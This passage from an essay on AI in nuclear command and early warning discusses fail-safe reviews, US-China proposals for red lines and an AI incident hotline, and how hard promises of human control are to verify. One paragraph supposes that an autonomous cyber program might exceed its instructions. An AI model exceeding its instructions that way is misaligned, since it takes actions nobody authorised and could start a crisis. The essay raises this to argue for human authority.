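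A limit on accidental launches would also cover only the "never" half of the always/never rule. A warning system that treated every alarm as false would meet it. Military planners would want a second limit, on the chance of missing a real attack, and tightening either limit would make the other harder to meet.

The European Leadership Network, a group that works on European security, proposed another way to gain time, which is to halt high-risk AI in nuclear command until states agree on a framework for assessing the risks. But states would first need to define "AI". *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a report on the five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, notes that these states already use older AI techniques in such systems. A halt on everything called AI would require them to remove software they have relied on for years, while a halt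 on deep learning alone would leave disputes about systems that combine it with older techniques.

### Sending in an independent reviewer

A fail-safe review needs less agreement on numbers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) defines such a review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States completed one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022.

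In her article, Isabelle Williams says she thinks keeping a human in the loop matters but isn't enough, because AI used elsewhere can still shape how leaders interpret a warning. She also argues that AI weakens three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement stays central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it.

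A review of warning software could start by mapping every program that changes, ranks or discards a satellite reading between the sensor and the president, including any that arrived through conventional projects. The reviewers would have full security clearance but no responsibility for the programme. They would then ask what happens when each program is wrong, whether any fault can affect both types of sensor, and what the officers see. They could also run false attacks through a copy of the system with the usual staff at the consoles.

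Such a review would test whether human control works in practice, which no public pledge does. It also suits software that outsiders may never see, because the reviewers can work in secret and report to the leaders who depend on the system.

The weakness of scheduled reviews is that the model can change between them. If a review takes place every five years and engineers retrain the model every three months, they will have changed it about 20 times by the next review. Reviewers would also need to return after important changes, and someone would have to decide in advance which changes are important. New training data, a new source of intelligence and a switch from human approval to automatic alerts would be good candidates.

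It is also hard to keep a review independent. The people who understand American nuclear command mostly work for the military or its contractors, and the people who understand advanced AI mostly work for companies that may want to sell it. Williams notes that each group knows little about the other's field. A review team would need people from both groups and some members with no stake in the answer.

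### Red lines and a hotline

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published more specific proposals. Both take part in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. The Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises their proposals, which neither government has publicly endorsed.

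Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. This matters for early warning because a sudden loss of satellite data could be a technical fault, a stray program or the first step in a nuclear strike.

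Jiang would forbid AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants China and the United States to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words for different levels of automation. The forms of control described earlier could supply part of that definition. For each step, the two sides would state whether it goes ahead if the person does nothing, how long the person has to decide, and what evidence the person sees.

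His last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software attacked the other's network, an official from the first country could call to say the attack was an accident or that an investigation had begun. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973.

The record with China is less encouraging. Chinese officials did not take American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A missile from Russia takes half an hour to arrive, and one from China does not take much longer. A hotline that goes unanswered for days could still help after a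 false intelligence report about a ship, but it would be useless in a false missile alarm unless officers on duty could answer and say what they knew.

### What an outsider could check

Arms-control treaties usually limit things people can count. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could visit bases, and both countries could monitor missile silos by satellite. Human control leaves no comparable evidence, because the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop may be one program setting that an operator could change in seconds. In September 2026, the Pentagon requested threat-warning software with this flexibility.

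Suppose a government invites foreign inspectors into a warning centre and shows them an officer approving each alert. The inspectors can confirm that the system could work that way that afternoon. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. On a later visit, a matching fingerprint would show that the program had not changed. But it would not show how the program handles unfamiliar data, and a different fingerprint might mean only that engineers had retrained the model. The government could also keep a second system in another building.

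States have a sound reason to refuse even this much inspection, because it could make an honest government's warning system less safe. Someone who knows how the program tells a missile from sunlight also knows something about how to hide a missile or fake one.

Outsiders may learn little about a system without access to it, as Perimeter shows. Four decades after it entered service, specialists still dispute whether it can launch without a final human decision. Evidence of building work at a command post can't show how the software behaves.

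Some promises are still much easier to check than others.

| Promise | What outsiders could observe | What a government could hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person orders any launch | Doctrine, exercises, the existence of command posts | An automatic mode |
| A person approves each alert | A demonstration | A setting changed afterwards |
| Two kinds of sensor confirm an attack | Radar sites and satellites | One computer that processes both streams |
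| The risk of accidental launch stays below a limit | The published method | The numbers used in it |
| Independent reviews take place | Who led them, and a public summary | The findings, and whether anyone acted on them |
| No autonomous cyberattack on nuclear command | Traces in the victim's own network | Whether a person ordered the attack |
| Officials answer an incident channel | Regular test calls | Whether the caller is telling the truth |

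The incident channel is the easiest to test, because an unanswered call is an obvious failure. Human approval of alerts matters more than the channel for judging an attack, but it is among the hardest to test.

A government can check whether its own military keeps a promise of human control much better than a rival can. Suppose a proper check of an alert takes two minutes, but the records show that officers approved 950 of the last 1,000 alerts within ten seconds. The officers were in the loop, but they could not have checked those 950 alerts properly. If supervisors had also planted 100 false tracks in exercises and the officers had caught only 60, a legislature with access to the results would know that the promise meant less than it seemed to.

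This would be one way to turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards", as the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for. A foreign government would still have to trust the legislature, and it would have no such assurance from a country without independent oversight of its military.

### What an unverifiable promise can still do

Saltini and Pan conclude that without a limit on the risk, promises to keep humans in the loop offer "little more than an illusion of safety". The objection is that a promise can change behaviour even if rivals can't check it. War on the Rocks counts the new US–China arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and improve communication. Countries can easily abandon such measures. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one of them, the Vienna Document.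 But once countries share expectations, a departure from them can serve as a warning.

A public promise of human control gives people inside a government grounds to insist on it. Contracting officials can require an approval step and refuse products without one. Instructors can train officers to reject an alert and run exercises in which rejecting it is correct. An engineer who discovers an unapproved automatic mode can cite the promise when reporting it. The promise works because somebody has to answer to a superior, a court or a legislature, so it probably works better in countries where these can block what officials do.

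There is only modest evidence that this happens. The wording of the 2022 review reappeared in the allies' joint paper and in Strategic Command's testimony, and officers repeat "in the loop" at conferences. This shows that the wording has influenced what officials say. The Pentagon's September 2026 request for alerts that can run automatically is evidence to the contrary. The request doesn't break the promise, because it isn't for nuclear command, but the promise evidently didn't discourage the Pentagon from making it.

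A promise of human control may also calm a rival. If Chinese planners believe that several people must judge any American alert before it can lead to a launch, they have less reason to treat an American false alarm as the start of a war. They will believe this more readily if the United States would want the rule for its own sake. Few leaders want to hand a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so promises about the launch decision are fairly credible but probably change little.

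Militaries are more tempted to automate early warning, where software saves real work and each step looks minor by itself. A promise of human control there would be harder for rivals to believe, but it would have more effect on what a military buys and how it trains people. Britain, France and the United States have promised human control over actions critical to informing a nuclear decision. They could publish a list of those actions without revealing how any sensor works.
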